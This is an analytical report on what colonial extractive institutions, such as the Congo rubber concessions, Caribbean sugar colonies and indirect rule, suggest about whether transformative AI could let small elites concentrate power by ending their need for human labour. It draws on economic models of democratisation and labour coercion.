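# What colonial extractive institutions suggest about power concentration after transformative AI

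## What is being compared

From the sixteenth century to the middle of the twentieth, a handful of European states ruled much of the rest of the world with few of their own people. Frankema and Buelens (2016), in the *Introduction* to a book on the Congo and Indonesia under colonial rule, estimate that about a third of humanity lived in European colonies in the first half of the twentieth century. Most of these colonies existed to make money for people other than their inhabitants. The rulers could not mine the silver or cut the cane themselves, so they relied on the inhabitants, or on people they brought in, to serve as workers, clerks, chiefs and soldiers.

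Several writers argue that advanced artificial intelligence could free rulers from needing the cooperation of large numbers of people, and that this would remove a main limit on their power. Colonial history helps test this argument because colonial subjects had almost no other protections. They had no vote and little standing in court. If being needed protects people, it should have protected them at least a little, and historians have considerable evidence on whether it did.

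### Extractive institutions

The economists Daron Acemoglu, Simon Johnson and James Robinson, who shared the 2024 Nobel prize in economics, popularised the term. Their 2001 paper, *Colonial Origins of Comparative Development*, placed European colonies between two extremes. At one end were "extractive states" such as the Belgian Congo, whose main purpose was to move the colony's resources to the coloniser. They offered little protection for private property and no checks against government seizure. At the other were colonies where Europeans settled in large numbers.

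Acemoglu (2025), in the *Nobel Lecture*, gives the later and broader version. Extractive institutions are designed to take resources and labour from a population, often for the benefit of a narrow elite. Inclusive institutions protect the property of a broad cross-section of society and give most people a chance to use their abilities. "Institutions" here covers both economic rules, such as who may own land or choose an occupation, and political ones, such as who can restrain the government. The distinction depends on how much of society is protected. English planters in Barbados held their estates very securely, but Acemoglu still treats Barbados as a leading case of extraction because most of its people were enslaved and had no right even to their own labour. In short, extractive institutions let a small group take wealth from a larger population that has little say in them.

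Economic historians of Africa have objected to the label "extractive". Austin (2008), in *The 'reversal of fortune' thesis and the compression of history*, argues that it lumps together different periods and different kinds of colony. He says that in African colonies without many European settlers, the government often had an interest in supporting African farmers and traders because it depended on their success. Richens (2009), in *The Economic Legacies of the ‘Thin White Line’*, calls the description of African colonial states as purely extractive "a gross simplification" and points to two neighbours that fit that description poorly. In the 1930s, Bechuanaland and Northern Rhodesia each had seven Europeans for every 1,000 Africans. After independence, income per head grew by more than 5 percent a year into the 1990s in Bechuanaland, now Botswana, but fell in Northern Rhodesia, now Zambia.

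*Bridging the Gap with the 'New' Economic History of Africa* (Frankema and van Waijenburg, 2023) traces part of this continuing quarrel to two groups of scholars with different aims. "Historical economists" use the past to test theories about why countries are rich or poor today, whereas "economic historians" mostly want to understand how African economies worked and changed. However well the statistical tests hold up, the historians' complaint is a strong one when the comparison is with AI. Calling an institution "extractive" identifies who gained but not whether the rulers needed a few thousand miners, a million farmers or nobody at all, and the comparison depends on whom they needed.

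### Five kinds of colonial rule

The British East India Company was a trading corporation with shareholders in London. From the 1760s until 1858 it also governed a growing part of India, collecting taxes and keeping its own army. Richard Holmes's *Sahib* (2005), a history of the British soldier in India, puts the European population there at around 41,000 in 1837, in a subcontinent of perhaps 200 million people. About 37,000 of the Europeans were soldiers and about 1,000 were civil servants. Most of the Company's soldiers, though, were Indian. A table for 1845 on The Victorian Web, an online archive, gives its forces as 13,715 Europeans and 235,684 Indians, not counting regiments of the British Crown. In 1857 many of the Indian soldiers rose against their commanders. The British won, but Company rule ended with that war, according to the National Army Museum, and the Crown then governed India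 directly.

Saint-Domingue, now Haiti, was a slave plantation colony that France held from 1697 until a revolution that began in 1791 and ended in independence in 1804. On the eve of the revolution, roughly half a million enslaved people, most of them born in Africa, produced sugar and coffee under some 30,000 whites. Free people of colour were about as numerous as the whites, and some of them also owned slaves. Nearly all of the island's original inhabitants had died under Spanish rule, so the planters bought their workforce from slave traders, and they had to keep buying because deaths exceeded births. Seventeen enslaved people to each white is a low ratio by colonial standards, presumably because gang labour in the cane fields needed closer supervision than a village that paid its tax once a year.

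Elsewhere the rulers left people in their villages and demanded work from them. In Peru the Spanish viceroy set up a labour draft called the mita, which lasted from 1573 to 1812. According to *Did the Colonial mita Cause a Population Collapse?* (Carpio and Guerrero, 2021), more than 200 indigenous communities had to send one-seventh of their adult men each year, mostly to the silver mine at Potosí, for between a third and half of an ordinary labourer's wage. The first draft brought 13,400 men to Potosí, a year after a census had recorded 1,077,697 indigenous people.

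The Dutch did something similar with crops. Under the Cultivation System, which began around 1830, the colonial government made peasants on Java grow coffee, sugar and indigo and paid them well below the market price. *The Demographic Effects of Colonialism* (de Zwart, Gallardo-Albarrán and Rijpma, 2022) describes how production targets passed from the colonial capital to European officials in each province, then to Javanese regents, and finally to village chiefs, who had to find the workers. VoxEU's summary of the same research, *Demographic effects of colonialism*, reports that over 70 percent of Javanese households were involved at the system's height. In the 1850s the profits supplied more than half of Dutch government revenue. Java had about 10 million people in 1840, while Frankema and Buelens put the number of Europeans in the whole Netherlands Indies at 8,935 in 1820 and 27,499 in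 1870. The government dropped the forced crops one by one from 1862, and compulsory coffee deliveries ended in 1917.

King Leopold II of Belgium admired the Java system and wanted one of his own. He held the Congo Free State as a personal colony from 1885 to 1908. Lowes and Montero, in *Concessions, Violence, and Indirect Rule*, study two companies to which Leopold granted rubber concessions in the northern Congo. One or two European agents ran each collecting post, with 25 to 80 riflemen recruited from other parts of the country. Every man in the surrounding villages owed about four kilograms of dried rubber a fortnight, and the riflemen imprisoned, whipped or killed those who fell short. Nobody knows how many people died. Lowes and Montero repeat an estimate of 10 million between 1880 and 1920, half the population. Frankema and Buelens suggest that the population fell from around 14 million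 in 1890 to 10 million in 1920, and follow the historian Jan Vansina in attributing the largest share of the fall to disease. They call their own figures guesstimates, which seems right for a country without a census. The rubber companies still share responsibility for the deaths from disease, since men who spent most of the fortnight in the forest could not tend their fields, and hungry villagers fell ill more easily.

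Indirect rule means governing through existing or invented local authorities instead of the coloniser's own officials. Britain relied on it in most of its African colonies from about 1900 until independence around 1960. Richens finds that in the late 1930s barely 3,000 European administrators governed nearly 90 million Africans across the British, French and Belgian colonies, or about one for every 30,000 people. Chiefs judged disputes, allocated land and collected taxes. Where there was no chief, the British appointed one, who could do little unless the community tolerated him. Indirect rule is a method of administration, so it could be combined with almost any way of making money. Rule through Java's regents and the Congo's captive village headmen was also indirect. On the Gold Coast, now Ghana, African farmers ran their own cocoa farms and the colonial government taxed the trade.

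Australia was a settler colony, where the newcomers came to stay and chiefly wanted land. The first British fleet landed a little over 1,000 people at Sydney in January 1788, most of them convicts. Estimates of the Aboriginal population then range from about 300,000 to a million or more. By 1901 there were some 3.8 million colonists and perhaps 100,000 Aboriginal people, the reverse of the usual colonial ratio. Acemoglu counts Australia among the places where extraction failed, because the poorer Europeans whom the authorities tried to exploit could move to an open frontier, and officials were less willing to treat them as harshly as the native population. This is a persuasive account of relations among the settlers, but the frontier was open because the colonists were taking it from Aboriginal people, whose labor they mostly did not need.

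### Transformative AI and power concentration

In this report, transformative AI means AI that can do most of the work people are now paid or ordered to do, with effects at least as large as those of the industrial revolution. Many writers define the term by its effects alone, as Holden Karnofsky of the grantmaker Open Philanthropy did in 2016. The condition about work matters for the colonial comparison because a machine that cured every disease, for example, would transform the world without making anyone less necessary to their government.

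By late 2026 AI had gone some way towards replacing human labour, furthest in writing software, but most paid work still needed people. Its progress in software is a poor guide to whether it can police a city or bring in a harvest, which are closer to what colonial rulers needed done.

Power is concentrated when a very small group can make decisions for a whole society without effective checks from anyone else. *Defining Extreme AI-driven Power Concentration* (Stead and Hobbs, 2026) sets stricter conditions for the extreme form. AI must enable one actor or a small group to acquire the power, the group must use it to severely disempower a majority of people, and the result must become so entrenched that nobody can meaningfully contest or reverse it. AI hardware is already concentrated. Stead and Hobbs report that Nvidia had 83 percent of the market for AI chips by value in the first quarter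 of 2026, and that Amazon, Microsoft and Google control more than two-thirds of the world's AI computing capacity. Colonial rule disempowered majorities, often for generations, but it did not meet the entrenchment condition, since nearly all of it ended. Colonial governors also usually answered to a home country with its own parliament, taxpayers and newspapers. The colonies are therefore evidence about how a small group rules a large one, but much weaker evidence about whether such rule could become permanent.

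### The other "AI colonialism"

Existing writing that compares AI with colonialism makes a different claim. *Artificial intelligence is creating a new colonial world order*, which introduced a 2022 MIT Technology Review series, argues that the AI industry enriches a few by taking data and cheap labour from communities that colonial empires had already impoverished. The series covers Venezuela, where data-labelling firms found desperate workers during an economic collapse, and South Africa, where companies built surveillance tools using data on people's faces and movements. The article acknowledges that the industry does not repeat colonial violence. Karen Hao, a journalist who worked on the series, extended the comparison in her book *Empire of AI* (2025), which also covers the minerals, water and energy that data centres consume.

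These writers describe an industry that depends on people and pays them badly. That dependence can also give workers leverage. The same series covers ride-hailing drivers in Indonesia who have organised to resist the algorithms that manage them, which they can do partly because the companies still need drivers. The argument about transformative AI is about what happens once companies or governments no longer need people. Both claims could be true at different times, since a firm can exploit its data labellers for years and then replace them with a model.

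### What rulers needed from the ruled

Stead and Hobbs argue that ordinary people in the past kept a stake in the system they lived under because those above them needed workers, customers, soldiers and help with governing. The colonial record suggests dividing these needs slightly differently, into production, administration, force and acceptance. Rulers needed people to produce silver, sugar or rubber, or a harvest they could tax. (Customers mostly belong here too, since people buy with what they earn.) Rulers needed help with administration, because 3,000 officials cannot judge the disputes of 90 million people. They also needed force, which they usually recruited locally. Finally, they needed enough of their subjects to accept their rule that the cost of force stayed down. They needed acceptance from enough people at home, too, to keep the colony funded and politically tolerable.

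Each need gave the ruled some leverage, meaning they could hurt their rulers by withholding work, obedience or support, or by revolting. Rulers could have one need without the others. A planter in Saint-Domingue wanted hard labour from enslaved people and cared little whether they thought French rule legitimate. The East India Company could let most Indian farmers grow what they liked, but it could not have lasted a year without its Indian soldiers. The colonists of Australia needed very little of any of the four from the people whose land they took.

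## The argument that AI ends rulers' need for people

An army of machines would have freed the East India Company from its dependence on Indian soldiers, many of whom rose against it in 1857. Several writers now extend this thought to every kind of work that rulers have needed people to do. In steps, the argument runs as follows:

1. Rulers have always needed many people to produce goods, run the administration and fight.
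2. That need gave people leverage over their rulers.
3. Leverage, more than goodwill, won people their rights and limited how much rulers took from them.
4. AI can fill the roles that people filled.
5. So rulers could keep their power while giving most people very little.

The first two steps are hard to dispute in outline, and the fourth is a forecast. Most of the disagreement is about the claim that leverage won people their rights. The centuries in which ordinary people gained the vote also brought new ideas about equality, competing political parties and wars between mass armies, and any of these might have mattered more than leverage. The conclusion is only about what rulers could do, so a reader may accept all five steps and still expect rulers to treat people well.

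### Who makes the argument

In *The Political-Economic Risks of AI*, Carvalho (2025) makes the argument in terms of class. Owners of capital have always depended on other people's labour and skill, and in his view this dependence held societies together. A feudal lord took much of what his peasants grew, but he could not farm the estate himself, and he lived among the steward, clerk, butcher and blacksmith who ran it. Industrial employers later needed healthy workers with some schooling, so they had a reason to accept public education and health care. Once machines do the work, the rich lose that interest in everyone else's welfare. They would also have no reason to support a universal basic income, a regular payment to every citizen often proposed as the remedy for mass unemployment.

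Carvalho imagines a family that converts its car factory to build robots, which then grow the family's food and clean its house. The family no longer sells cars or pays cooks, so a government that taxes wages, sales and profits collects nothing from it. This conclusion is somewhat hasty, since governments taxed land long before they taxed incomes, and they could tax robots too if they had the power to collect. Carvalho calls the scenario a tail risk, meaning an unlikely but very bad outcome, and thinks its closest precedent is what colonialism did to indigenous societies.

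*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that this outcome could come about without anyone wanting it. It holds that people keep institutions working in their favour in two ways. They do so deliberately when they vote, strike and choose what to buy. They also do so without trying to, because an economy or a government that depends on them stops working if it fails them badly enough. This second influence is easy to overlook because every society so far has had it. AI weakens it through ordinary competition. A company that insists on human managers loses business to one that does not, and a state that insists on human officers fears falling behind its rivals.

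Kulveit and colleagues describe three ways that governments depend on people, each of which AI could weaken. Governments would tax the profits of AI instead of citizens' work. Machines would replace police and soldiers, who can refuse an order. Judges and officials, who now use discretion in applying the law, would leave more of those decisions to AI systems. In the milder outcome, people stay comfortable and elections continue, but politicians ask AI systems which laws to pass and even what the law is. In the worse outcome, people cannot afford land, energy or food, even though the economy looks rich in the statistics.

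It is not clear that rulers keep their power in this scenario, because a cabinet that cannot follow what its own ministries are doing has lost power along with everyone else. The colonial comparison therefore fits less well here than it does for Carvalho's version, since colonial officials knew who was gaining from the colony. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of such gradual scenarios, observes that they assume uninterrupted technical progress. This matters because a long pause would give people time to notice what was happening and protect themselves while employers and armies still needed them.

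Another version, called the "intelligence curse", compares AI with oil. A rentier state lives on income from a resource such as oil instead of taxes on its people's work. Most governments have a financial reason to fund schools, roads and fair courts, because productive citizens pay more tax. Companies have a similar reason to pay well for staff they cannot replace. A state that lived on revenue from a few AI firms would lose its financial reason to invest in people, and so would the firms. Many oil states do neglect their citizens, although Norway does not. The comparison probably understates the problem, since oil runs out and still requires people to pump it and guard the pipelines. It also suggests that strong institutions could help protect citizens, since Norway already had a working democracy and an honest civil service when it found oil.

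In an April 2025 report on AI-enabled coups, Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar worry about a sudden seizure of power by a leader who no longer has to persuade soldiers to take part. This could happen much earlier than the other scenarios, perhaps while most people still have jobs, because a coup depends on controlling the armed forces and a few key offices.

If these writers are right, democracy may owe much to temporary conditions. States have existed for about 5,000 years, but democracy has been common for only the last 200 or so. Industry may have helped it in two ways. Industrialists had less to fear from elections than landowners did, because voters can divide up a landed estate more easily than a car factory. They also had more to fear from refusing elections, because crowded cities, conscript armies and long supply chains made unrest more damaging. Full automation could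 reverse both changes. If most people lived on welfare payments and a few lived on investments, voters would have strong reason to demand large transfers, and the few would lose little by refusing them.

Von Knebel (2026), in *Tearing at the Seams?*, reviews the main theories of why democracy arose and lasted, and concludes that automation threatens the conditions behind most of them. He also describes a democratic advantage that has little to do with labour. Dictatorships have been bad at handling information, as Soviet planners found when they tried to run an economy from the centre. Von Knebel thinks AI is more likely to remove this advantage than any other, since a government may now gain by putting all its data in one place.

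### Why elites extend the vote

All these versions rely on some account of how leverage turns into rights. The best known is in Acemoglu and Robinson's *Why Did the West Extend the Franchise?* (2000). They start by asking why the rich of nineteenth-century Europe let the poor vote, given that a poor majority with the vote will tax the rich.

In their model, a rich elite governs a poor majority. The poor can rebel only now and then. If they do, they take over the country's wealth, but the revolt destroys part of it. Suppose average income is 100, the poor make up 80 percent of the population, and 60 percent of the wealth survives. Each poor person then gets 0.6 × 100 ÷ 0.8, or 75, so a poor person who earned 40 before the revolt gains from it.

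The elite can prevent a revolt by handing out money until the danger passes or by giving the poor the vote. The vote costs the elite more, because the poor will then set taxes every year. But where chances to revolt are rare, only the vote will satisfy the poor. They don't trust a promise of future payments, because they know the money will stop once the danger passes. Where the poor can often threaten revolt, the elite has to keep paying, so its promises are believable and it can keep power without giving them the vote.

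This last result is surprising, and Acemoglu and Robinson use it to explain Germany. In the late nineteenth century, Germany had the largest left-wing party in Europe, yet it introduced the welfare state while a Prussian oligarchy went on governing. Britain had weaker unions and no strong socialist party, but its elite extended the vote. South Korea and Taiwan may be similar to Germany. After the communist victory in China, South Korea redistributed half of its farmland and Taiwan about a quarter, and neither became a democracy until much later.

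The British evidence is the most detailed. Riots broke out repeatedly in the two decades before the Reform Act of 1832, and the prime minister, Earl Grey, told parliament that he wanted reform "to prevent the necessity of revolution". He conceded as little as he could, and the Act raised the electorate to 813,000 but left some 23 million people without a vote. The next extension of the vote, in 1867, followed an economic slump and riots in Hyde Park, and raised the electorate from 1.4 million to 2.5 million. Taxes then rose from about 8 percent of national product in 1867 to almost 19 percent in 1927. The share of ten-year-olds in school rose from 40 percent in 1870 to 100 percent by 1900.

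Acemoglu and Robinson (2018) corrected the paper, and *Democratization as a Continuous Choice* (2020) comments on their revised main proposition. The exact conditions are therefore less settled than the verbal argument.

In the 2000 model, the elite cannot use force or take back the vote once it has granted it, and both possibilities matter a great deal for AI. Acemoglu and Robinson's *Economic Origins of Dictatorship and Democracy* (2006) adds repression. An elite facing unrest can make concessions, repress or democratise, and it democratises when repression is too costly and nobody believes its promises. Another paper by Acemoglu and Robinson suggests that small concessions may look like weakness and invite larger demands, which leaves an elite to choose between repression and full democracy. If that is right, people would lose the small concessions as well as the large ones when repression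 is cheap. Acemoglu and Robinson's *A Theory of Political Transitions* (1999) points out that a democracy that taxes the rich gives them a motive to overthrow it. The AI argument is about this situation in countries that are already democracies.

The original model also gives little support to the idea that people lose political power when they lose their jobs. In the model, the poor threaten the elite because they can seize its wealth, whether or not anyone needs their work. Suppose AI cuts a poor person's income from 40 to 5 and leaves average income at 100. A revolt that pays each poor person 75 becomes far more attractive than before, and revolt would still pay if it destroyed 95 percent of the country's wealth. Mass unemployment alone should therefore make the poor harder to ignore. The elite is safe only if AI also makes revolt hopeless, which depends much more on police and armies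 than on factories.

### A worked example

The same point follows from a simpler calculation that includes strikes. Suppose a country's yearly output is Y and workers can withhold a share s of it by refusing to work. The rulers can tolerate the strike and lose sY, end it by repression at a cost of R, or end it by giving the workers what they want at a cost of C. They concede when C is less than both sY and R.

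If Y = 100, s = 0.6, R = 30 and C = 20, a strike costs the rulers 60, repression costs 30 and concession costs 20, so they concede. If AI then does most of the work and policing, so that s falls to 0.05 and R to 2, a strike costs 5, repression costs 2 and concession still costs 20, so they repress. The table adds the cases in which AI changes only s or only R.

| Situation | Put up with the strike (sY) | Repress (R) | Concede (C) | Rulers' cheapest choice |
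|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before AI | 60 | 30 | 20 | Concede |
| AI replaces workers only | 5 | 30 | 20 | Put up with the strike |
| AI replaces police only | 60 | 2 | 20 | Repress |
| AI replaces both | 5 | 2 | 20 | Repress |

Either change is enough to end the concession. If a government automated the police first, it could therefore stop listening to its people long before AI had taken most jobs. The smaller of sY and R is also the most workers can get from their rulers by pressure alone. It falls from 30 to 2, so workers might still win something, but only if it cost their rulers very little.

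Growth can lead rulers to concede again, but only if repression is expensive. If AI raised output tenfold, to 1,000, workers who could withhold only 5 percent of it could still cost the rulers 50. The rulers would then concede if repression cost 30, but not if it cost 2, however large the economy grew. In the long run, then, the cost of repression matters more than the share of work that people still do.

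The example overstates workers' bargaining power in some ways, because it assumes that they all strike together and can live without wages while they do. It also leaves out the possibility that rulers pay out of goodwill, which is easier when a payment of 20 comes out of 1,000 rather than 100. And R is not really a separate number, because before AI it included the pay and loyalty of the people who did the repressing, which gave them leverage too.

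### Other explanations of democracy

If people won the vote for reasons unrelated to their usefulness, they might keep it after they stopped being useful. The most hopeful possibility is that Enlightenment ideas won it for them, by making a society that denied most of its members the vote seem unjust even to its elites. Acemoglu and Robinson object that the timing is wrong. Educated Europeans everywhere could read Rousseau and Paine by the early nineteenth century, yet Germany and Sweden became democracies only around 1918. This objection is reasonable but not decisive, since ideas can take generations to change how countries are governed.

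Acemoglu and Robinson do accept that changed values explain votes for women, at least in Britain. Suffragettes cut telegraph wires and bombed railway stations, but they never came close to a revolution. Acemoglu and Robinson suggest that the elite could give way to principle because women's votes would not shift much money from rich to poor. This precedent is discouraging for an automated economy, in which most people would depend on transfers and almost every vote would be about money.

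Elites may also have extended the vote to compete with each other. In 1866 Benjamin Disraeli led the Conservatives in defeating a Liberal reform bill that its opponents thought too generous. The next year he passed a more radical one himself, perhaps hoping that the new voters would be grateful. Acemoglu and Robinson doubt this explanation and think both parties saw reform as inevitable and fought over its details. The Conservatives lost the next election, and they could have predicted this because the reform increased the electorate by 145 percent in the towns and only 45 percent in the counties, where the party was strong.

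Even so, competition within the elite may help sustain an existing democracy. Carvalho notes an old view of elections as a way for elite factions to take turns in power. On that view, democracy does not depend on workers being economically useful, as long as rival factions need an agreed way to settle who governs. In a country with several strong AI companies and several strong political parties, people could keep their rights even after losing their jobs. Those rights would be in danger if one group got far ahead, or if, as Carvalho fears, AI gave the whole elite the same interests. This is partly why he treats competition policy as the critical economic remedy.

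War competes with revolution as an explanation for why rulers shared power. Rulers who needed mass armies offered political rights in exchange for military service, and those who needed money for war offered them in exchange for taxes. Von Knebel observes that European countries passed most of their universal suffrage laws around major wars. This explanation still supports the broader claim that rulers gave rights to people they needed. Drones and other autonomous weapons would end the need for mass armies, which would remove this reason to share power.

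Von Knebel doubts that fear of revolt was the main reason for democracy. He cites research that finds little connection between democracy and how heavily armed a population is, and the example of Libya, where citizens owned 15.5 guns per 100 people and still needed NATO air power to bring down Gaddafi. This is a poor test of Acemoglu and Robinson's theory, in which the threat comes more from strikes, riots and crowds than from private guns. Better evidence comes from how governments responded to revolutions in neighbouring countries. Democratic Audit's *The threat of revolution can play a pivotal role in spurring democratisation* notes that Denmark, Luxembourg, Belgium and the Netherlands all introduced democratic reforms after the 1848 revolutions in France and parts of Germany. It also concedes that many large demonstrations led to no obvious reform. Fear of revolt was probably one cause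 among several, and its importance varied from country to country.

### Boix's doubts

The political scientist Carles Boix is less worried about rich democracies. In *AI and the Economic and Informational Foundations of Democracy* (Boix, 2021), he starts from the idea that a democracy lasts when those who lose an election would rather accept the result than suffer the losses involved in imposing a dictatorship. They accept it more easily when incomes are high, inequality is low and the rich can move their assets abroad if taxes rise too far. AI would increase inequality, and under full automation the owners of capital would receive all the income from production. But AI would also make rich countries richer, and Boix expects digital know-how to be easy to move across borders.

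He relies mainly on the historical record. Between 1800 and 2007 democracy broke down 69 times, half of them in countries with incomes below $2,500 a head and none in countries above $10,000. But every rich democracy in that record also needed its people to work, pay taxes and usually to fight, so we cannot tell from the record whether wealth or this need protected them. Oil states are better evidence because they are rich without needing much tax from their citizens.

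Boix also expects elections to correct much of the damage, because politicians who fear losing office will respond to workers who lose their jobs, perhaps by offering retraining or blocking some technology. He recognises that this works only while politicians answer to voters rather than donors. In the United States, the richest 0.01 percent of households gave 10 to 15 percent of federal campaign contributions until the early 1990s, and 40 percent in 2012.

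Boix's point about movable assets is less convincing now that AI depends on enormous data centres, which their owners cannot move abroad when a new government raises taxes. By his reasoning, owners of assets that cannot move have more reason to resist democracy.

His outlook for authoritarian countries is much closer to the argument he doubts. Rulers there face no election that would force them to respond, and AI helps them find and stop opponents early. Most colonial subjects also had no vote to rely on if their rulers stopped needing them.

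## What the need for labour did for the people who worked

Workers can gain leverage when there are too few of them, because employers have to compete for them and wages rise. But scarcity also gives employers a reason to stop workers from leaving, and most colonial employers had the magistrates and the police on their side. Labour coercion, the economists' term for making people work by force or threat for less than they would freely accept, was common in colonies that were desperately short of workers.

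### Scarce workers and serfdom

The MIT economist Evsey Domar thought that a shortage of labour could itself lead to serfdom. His paper *The Causes of Slavery* (1969) begins with Russia, where peasants were free in 1550 and serfs a century later. The Russian state was fighting long wars that taxes could not pay for, so it gave its soldiers estates to live on. The estates were worth little without peasants to farm them. From 1552, Russian conquests along the Volga opened up better soil. Many peasants left for it, and landholders in the central districts competed fiercely for those who stayed. Smaller landholders could not match the privileges and protection that great nobles used to attract peasants, so they pressed the government, which gradually took away the peasants' right to move.

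If anyone can take up empty land and grow 100 sacks of grain a year, nobody will work for a landlord for much less than 100 sacks, and a landlord who pays that much has nothing left. Giving landlords legal title to all the land hardly helps them, because they will bid wages back up as long as peasants can move between estates. But if the government forbids peasants to move, and a peasant can survive on 40 sacks, the landlord can keep 60. Domar concludes that a country can have any two of free land, free peasants and landowners who do not work, but never all three. The northern United States had free land and free farmers, so it had few great estates. The South had free land and a planter class that bought slaves to work it.

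Employers may keep using coercion even when free workers produce more. If a free worker produces 100 and costs 80 in wages, while a slave produces 70 and costs 30 to keep, the owner makes 20 from the free worker and 40 from the slave. The country as a whole would gain from emancipation, but the owner would lose.

Domar admitted that his theory could not predict which two of the three a country would end up with, because that depended on politics. England was his hardest case because it had plenty of land and few people after the Black Death, yet serfdom did not come back. He guessed that the landowners were divided, since those who had lost the most peasants wanted other landowners' peasants to be free to move. VoxEU's *Labour scarcity and labour coercion* cites several historians who drew the opposite lesson from the same period, that scarce labour weakened serfdom because vacant farms gave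 peasants somewhere else to go.

Klein and Ogilvie's *Was Domar Right?* tested the theory on 11,349 serf villages in Bohemia in 1757. On balance, landlords used more coercion where there was more land per worker, although the effect weakened as land became more plentiful. Serfdom existed in all these villages, so the result is about how landlords used a power they already had. Many colonial employers, too, already had the power to coerce workers. The economic historian Leigh Gardner argues that African elites of the nineteenth and twentieth centuries turned first to more coerced labour when they saw opportunities for growth.

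### How much force an employer uses

A shortage of labour can either free workers or bind them. *The Economics of Labor Coercion* (Acemoglu and Wolitzky, 2011) presents a model in which both can happen. An employer has a job that yields something worth V if it succeeds and nothing if it fails. The worker has an outside option worth u, perhaps free land or another job. The employer chooses an amount of force, g, which can include guns, guards, confiscated papers or a friendly judge. At the same time, the employer offers a wage for success and a punishment for failure. A worker who refuses the offer eventually gets away but suffers harm g first, which leaves him with u − g. A worker who accepts chooses his effort, a, which is the probability that the job succeeds.

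The employer can see results but not effort, so he has to reward success. Each unit of force makes refusing the job one unit worse for the worker, which lets the employer cut the reward by one unit. He saves this money only when the worker succeeds, because a worker who fails gets no wage anyway. Force is therefore most profitable against people who work hard and often succeed. When the product sells for more, the employer wants more effort and uses more force to get it cheaply. When the worker has a better outside option, effort becomes more expensive, so the employer settles for less of it and has less use for force, although one might expect him to use more on workers who have somewhere better to go.

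The table shows an example in which force g costs the employer g²/2 and effort a costs the worker −ln(1 − a) − a. The employer then does best by setting g equal to a, where a solves V − u = a/(1 − a) − ln(1 − a) − a.

| Case | V | u | Force (g) | Wage for success | Worker's outcome (u − g) | Employer's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 1.3 | 0.1 | 0.50 | 0.29 | −0.40 | 0.38 |
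| Product worth more | 1.9 | 0.1 | 0.60 | 0.41 | −0.50 | 0.71 |
| Better outside option | 1.3 | 0.5 | 0.41 | 0.62 | 0.09 | 0.20 |

When the product becomes more valuable, the worker's wage goes up but he is worse off, because he works harder and under a greater threat. Wages are therefore a poor guide to how well coerced workers live. When his outside option improves by 0.4, he gains more than that, 0.49, because the employer also uses less force. The employer's profit falls by almost half, so the employer would pay a good deal to make the worker's outside option worse.

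In this example force depends only on the gap between V and u. A shortage of workers can widen the gap by raising the price of what they produce, or narrow it by raising the wages they could get elsewhere. Acemoglu and Wolitzky suggest that this is why falling populations coincided with stronger serfdom in eastern Europe, where crop prices probably rose, and weaker serfdom in the west, where peasants could escape to the towns.

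These results depend on the employer being unable to see how hard people work. If he could demand a set level of effort and check that he got it, the amount of force he used would no longer depend on the price of the product or on the worker's outside option. Effort was easier to check in gang labour under an overseer than when people gathered rubber alone in a forest, and software that monitors workers all day could make it easier still. A better outside option would still help workers whose effort could be checked, but it would no longer lead their employers to use less force.

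### The sugar colonies after emancipation

After slavery ended in Britain's Caribbean colonies on 1 August 1838, at least half of the freed people in many colonies left the plantations by early autumn, and wages rose sharply. The planters set out to make the alternatives to plantation work worse. They evicted families from their cottages and destroyed their crops if they refused to work long hours at harvest. Colonial governments kept public land off the market, which in Trinidad meant 83 percent of the island, and often taxed small plots more heavily than large estates. Magistrates, many of them former overseers, jailed people for setting foot on abandoned plantations. Some colonies also paid to bring in indentured workers from India, and many made it hard for freed people to emigrate. By 1848 wages were back at their old level.

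Dippel, Greif and Trefler (2015), in *Outside Options, Coercion, and Wages*, followed 14 of these colonies until 1913, using the statistics that each sent to London every year. The price of sugar fell by three-quarters over that time, but on the whole wages did not fall, even though the plantations were the main employers. Dippel and colleagues argue that cheap sugar reduced the demand for labour but also weakened the planters' power, because many were ruined and could no longer keep people off the land.

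To separate the two effects, they measured the planters' power by sugar's share of each colony's exports and compared each colony with itself over time. They estimate that wages fell by 24 percent in colonies that stayed with sugar, while in colonies that gave it up completely, wages rose by 20 percent and the imprisonment rate fell by 53 percent. The clearest contrast is between Barbados, where plantations held nearly all the land, and the Virgin Islands, where hurricanes destroyed the plantations and the price of sugar was too low to justify rebuilding them. Freed people in the Virgin Islands began raising livestock on their own plots. Within 20 years, wages there had risen about 2.7-fold relative to wages in Barbados.

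Higher wages might have caused sugar's decline rather than resulted from it. Dippel and colleagues checked this by using only the part of the decline predicted by hurricanes and by how much land suited sugar cane, and they got almost the same results. Imprisonment is a rough measure of coercion because it includes ordinary crime, although in Grenada two-thirds of court cases between 1850 and 1890 were about this kind of coercion. The size of the effect is less certain than its direction. In VoxEU's *Labour coercion and outside options*, they write that halving the plantations' power raised wages by 60 percent, with about three-quarters of the effect due to reduced coercion, but the main estimate in their working paper implies a rise of only about 25 percent.

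Some freed people also gained political power once they had land. Jamaica had 2,114 smallholdings in 1838 and 50,000 in 1860. The smallholders voted with town merchants and lawyers, and by mid-century the planters' party had lost its majority in the island's assembly. At one point as many as 38 percent of the members were black. But the new voters could not always protect these gains. When elections turned against them, planters in several colonies got the local parliament to replace itself with a council appointed in London. In 1865 a trespass case set off a rebellion in Jamaica in which 600 people died.

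All this fits poorly with a simple version of the argument about AI, because freed people gained most where planters had almost stopped needing their labour.

### Rubber in the Congo

The rubber companies of the Congo Free State badly needed labour. Demand for rubber soared after the invention of the pneumatic tyre. Gathering it from wild vines required almost no equipment or training, so a company's output depended mainly on how many men it could send into the forest and how long it could keep them there.

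The companies got this labour by force. According to Lowes and Montero, the companies counted the men in each village to set its quota and gave their European agents a financial stake in the amount delivered. At each post they stationed riflemen, with another 65 to 100 armed sentries in the surrounding villages. In 1903 one post received 17,600 rifle cartridges. Soldiers had to bring back a human hand for every bullet they used, to prove they had not wasted ammunition. Sentries held men's families hostage until the rubber arrived, and in July 1902, 44 chiefs from the villages around a single post were in prison. The law limited compulsory labour to 40 hours a month, but the state's own inquiry, quoted in Arthur Conan Doyle's *The Crime of the Congo*, reported that a rubber gatherer had barely two or three days at home before the next demand.

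Better-paid work existed in the Congo, but villagers were not free to take it. The British consul Roger Casement reported in *Correspondence and Report from His Majesty's Consul at Boma* (1904) that he paid the local crew of his steamer about two francs a week in wages and food money, much as other private employers did. A householder in one village he visited received less than that for a year of compulsory service to the government. Each man had to stay in his town and have his next delivery ready, for fear of punishment.

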